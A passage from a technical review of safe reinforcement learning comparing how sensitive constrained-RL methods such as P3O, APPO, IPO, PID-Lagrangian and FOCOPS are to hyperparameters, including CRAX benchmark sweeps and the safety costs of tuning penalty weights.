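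Normalization let Zhang and colleagues use the same κ on every task, with little sensitivity to its exact value. When they changed the cost limit on AntCircle, P3O's cost settled at the limit each time. Some of the same researchers later found that USL's learning curves were similarly almost identical once κ was large enough, while the Lagrangian methods depended on the multiplier's step size, especially the one with a multiplier network.

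Normalization removes the dependence on units, but not on the limit. A κ of 20 seems to work because it is far larger than necessary.

### APPO's test at a second limit

Dai and colleagues tuned APPO, IPO and P3O on Point Goal with a cost limit of 50, then trained with the same settings at a limit of 25. APPO controlled the cost precisely at both limits, but they concluded that IPO and P3O may need further tuning when the limit changes. APPO controlled the cost less well without the multiplier, when only the quadratic penalty remained.

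The theory predicts this because APPO learns the new λ* when the limit changes, while a fixed κ does not adjust. The IPO result is also evidence against Liu and colleagues' claim that t can stay fixed. The P3O result is harder to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' own test on AntCircle, but the two tests used different tasks, and each favored the method of the researchers who ran it. IPO and P3O can probably be tuned to meet the lower limit, because both finished within it on Point Goal in Dai and colleagues' main results.

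APPO has its own settings, including a starting σ and a growth factor, and Dai and colleagues report stable results over a wide range of them. They also say that PID's three gains are sensitive and take a long time to tune, whereas Stooke and colleagues tuned the gains by hand to show how easy it was.

### The CRAX sweeps

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test and had no method of their own to promote. Their paper, *CRAX*, introduces a benchmark that runs on graphics processors and simulates 25 to 180 times as many steps per second as Safety-Gymnasium. They changed one setting at a time on three tasks with a cost limit of 25, using three seeds per setting.

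The settings mostly had little effect on final cost. On the two tasks with a point robot, the plain method and PID exceeded the limit by more than 1 in only one configuration, PID with K_P lowered from 10 to 1, where the cost was 28.3. On the third task, in which a two-jointed arm reaches for targets, raising the plain method's step size from 3 to 30 raised the final cost from 24.0 to 28.3. Final costs don't show whether a bad setting caused swings during training.

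P3O was less robust, but the version in CRAX doesn't have a fixed κ. It starts at 0.01, grows by a factor of 1.1 when cost is over the limit and shrinks by a factor of 0.9 otherwise, which makes it a kind of learned multiplier. The growth factor then shifts the cost at which training settles. κ holds steady only if its increases and decreases cancel out, and a simple calculation gives the share of updates that must be over the limit for this to happen:

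| Growth factor | Share of updates over the limit | Final cost, Point Push | Final cost, arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 68% | 26.2 | 30.4 |
| 1.1 | 53% | 25.3 | 25.4 |
| 1.3 | 29% | 22.5 | 21.1 |

The final costs rank in the same order as the shares. A user who picks a growth factor for speed is also choosing a safety margin.

Reward depended much more on the ordinary PPO settings than on the safety ones. On Point Push, lowering PPO's clipping range ε from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the plain Lagrangian method's reward from 25.3 to 81.2, PID's from 31.4 to 81.4 and P3O's from 34.0 to 82.1, with almost no change in cost. FOCOPS, which doesn't use clipping, earned 50.3, so it ranked first of the four when the others used ε = 0.3 and last when they used ε = 0.1.

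The smaller differences in reward mean little with three seeds. Tomilin and colleagues found that the 95% confidence interval for such averages extends about 40% of the mean in each direction with three seeds and 22% with five.

### Did every method get the same chance?

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) shows, outside safe reinforcement learning, that the tuning budget can change which method performs best. It also finds that performance usually depends on a few settings, which aren't always the same from one task to the next.

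Chance alone favors the method with more trials. If two methods are equally good and their scores vary randomly from trial to trial, the best of 25 trials will on average be about 2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 5 about 1.2. Retraining the chosen configuration with new seeds removes this advantage, but a larger search will still find better settings if they exist.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats tuning as part of the method. It recommends giving every algorithm a comparable opportunity to do well, though not necessarily the same settings, and choosing settings for safe reinforcement learning by cost as well as reward.

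Few of the comparisons between these five families clearly meet that standard. Zhang and colleagues warn that a badly chosen starting value or step size can be catastrophic for PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS, yet the P3O paper lists a single setting for each. *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses settings that Ji and colleagues had tuned, and suggests that these may show the baselines at their best. But in an additional experiment it changed every baseline's learning rate to 0.001, so they no longer had the tuned settings. By contrast, Lu and colleagues tried 15 times as many configurations for PPO-Lagrangian as for their own method in their log-linear experiments.

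*Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets a better example. It tests three learning rates for every algorithm, then several cost limits, and reports every configuration it tried. But to save computation, it gives the policy and the multiplier the same learning rate, so it never varies the ratio between the two rates, which matters in Baelde's analysis.

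Safety layers also need a fair hyperparameter search, since no single default penalty weight would have suited all four tasks in Markgraf and colleagues' experiments. Their penalty critic trained stably at every weight tested on the pendulum and building tasks, but only at higher weights on the quadrotor task. On the obstacle task, it trained best at a low weight.

### When the search itself is unsafe

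A failed trial in a simulator wastes only computing time, but if the agent learns while in use, each trial that breaks the limit exposes people or equipment to the hazard.

Suppose someone tunes κ on the two-action problem with the reward of 4, starting at 1 and doubling it after each failure. κ = 1 and κ = 2 both lead to p = 1. At κ = 4, every policy from 0.2 to 1 is equally good, so the run may still end far over the limit. Of these values, only κ = 8 works. A paper that plots only the κ = 8 run omits the violations from the earlier runs. A learned multiplier is adjusted within a single run, so the plot includes the violations that occur during the adjustment. Comparing the two curves therefore undercounts the violations it took to find the fixed penalty.

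Starting with a large κ and lowering it avoids those early failures, but a small reduction can abruptly make the method unsafe. In this example, κ = 4.1 is still safe in theory, while κ = 3.9 sends p to 1. The main warning sign is that the policy takes longer and longer to return within the limit after crossing it.

A log barrier can be tuned more gradually, starting from the safe side. In the original example, with a reward of 2, doubling t three times from 5 to 40 moves the policy from p = 0.1 to 0.1875. The user can stop when the remaining slack is close to the error in the cost estimate, which with batches of 1,000 actions happens at about t = 40. Liu and colleagues' procedure works in the opposite direction, starting with a large t and so trying the thinnest margins first. The gradual search requires policy steps short enough not to jump the barrier. A safety layer's margin can be tuned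 the same way, from wide to narrow, if the layer's model is accurate.
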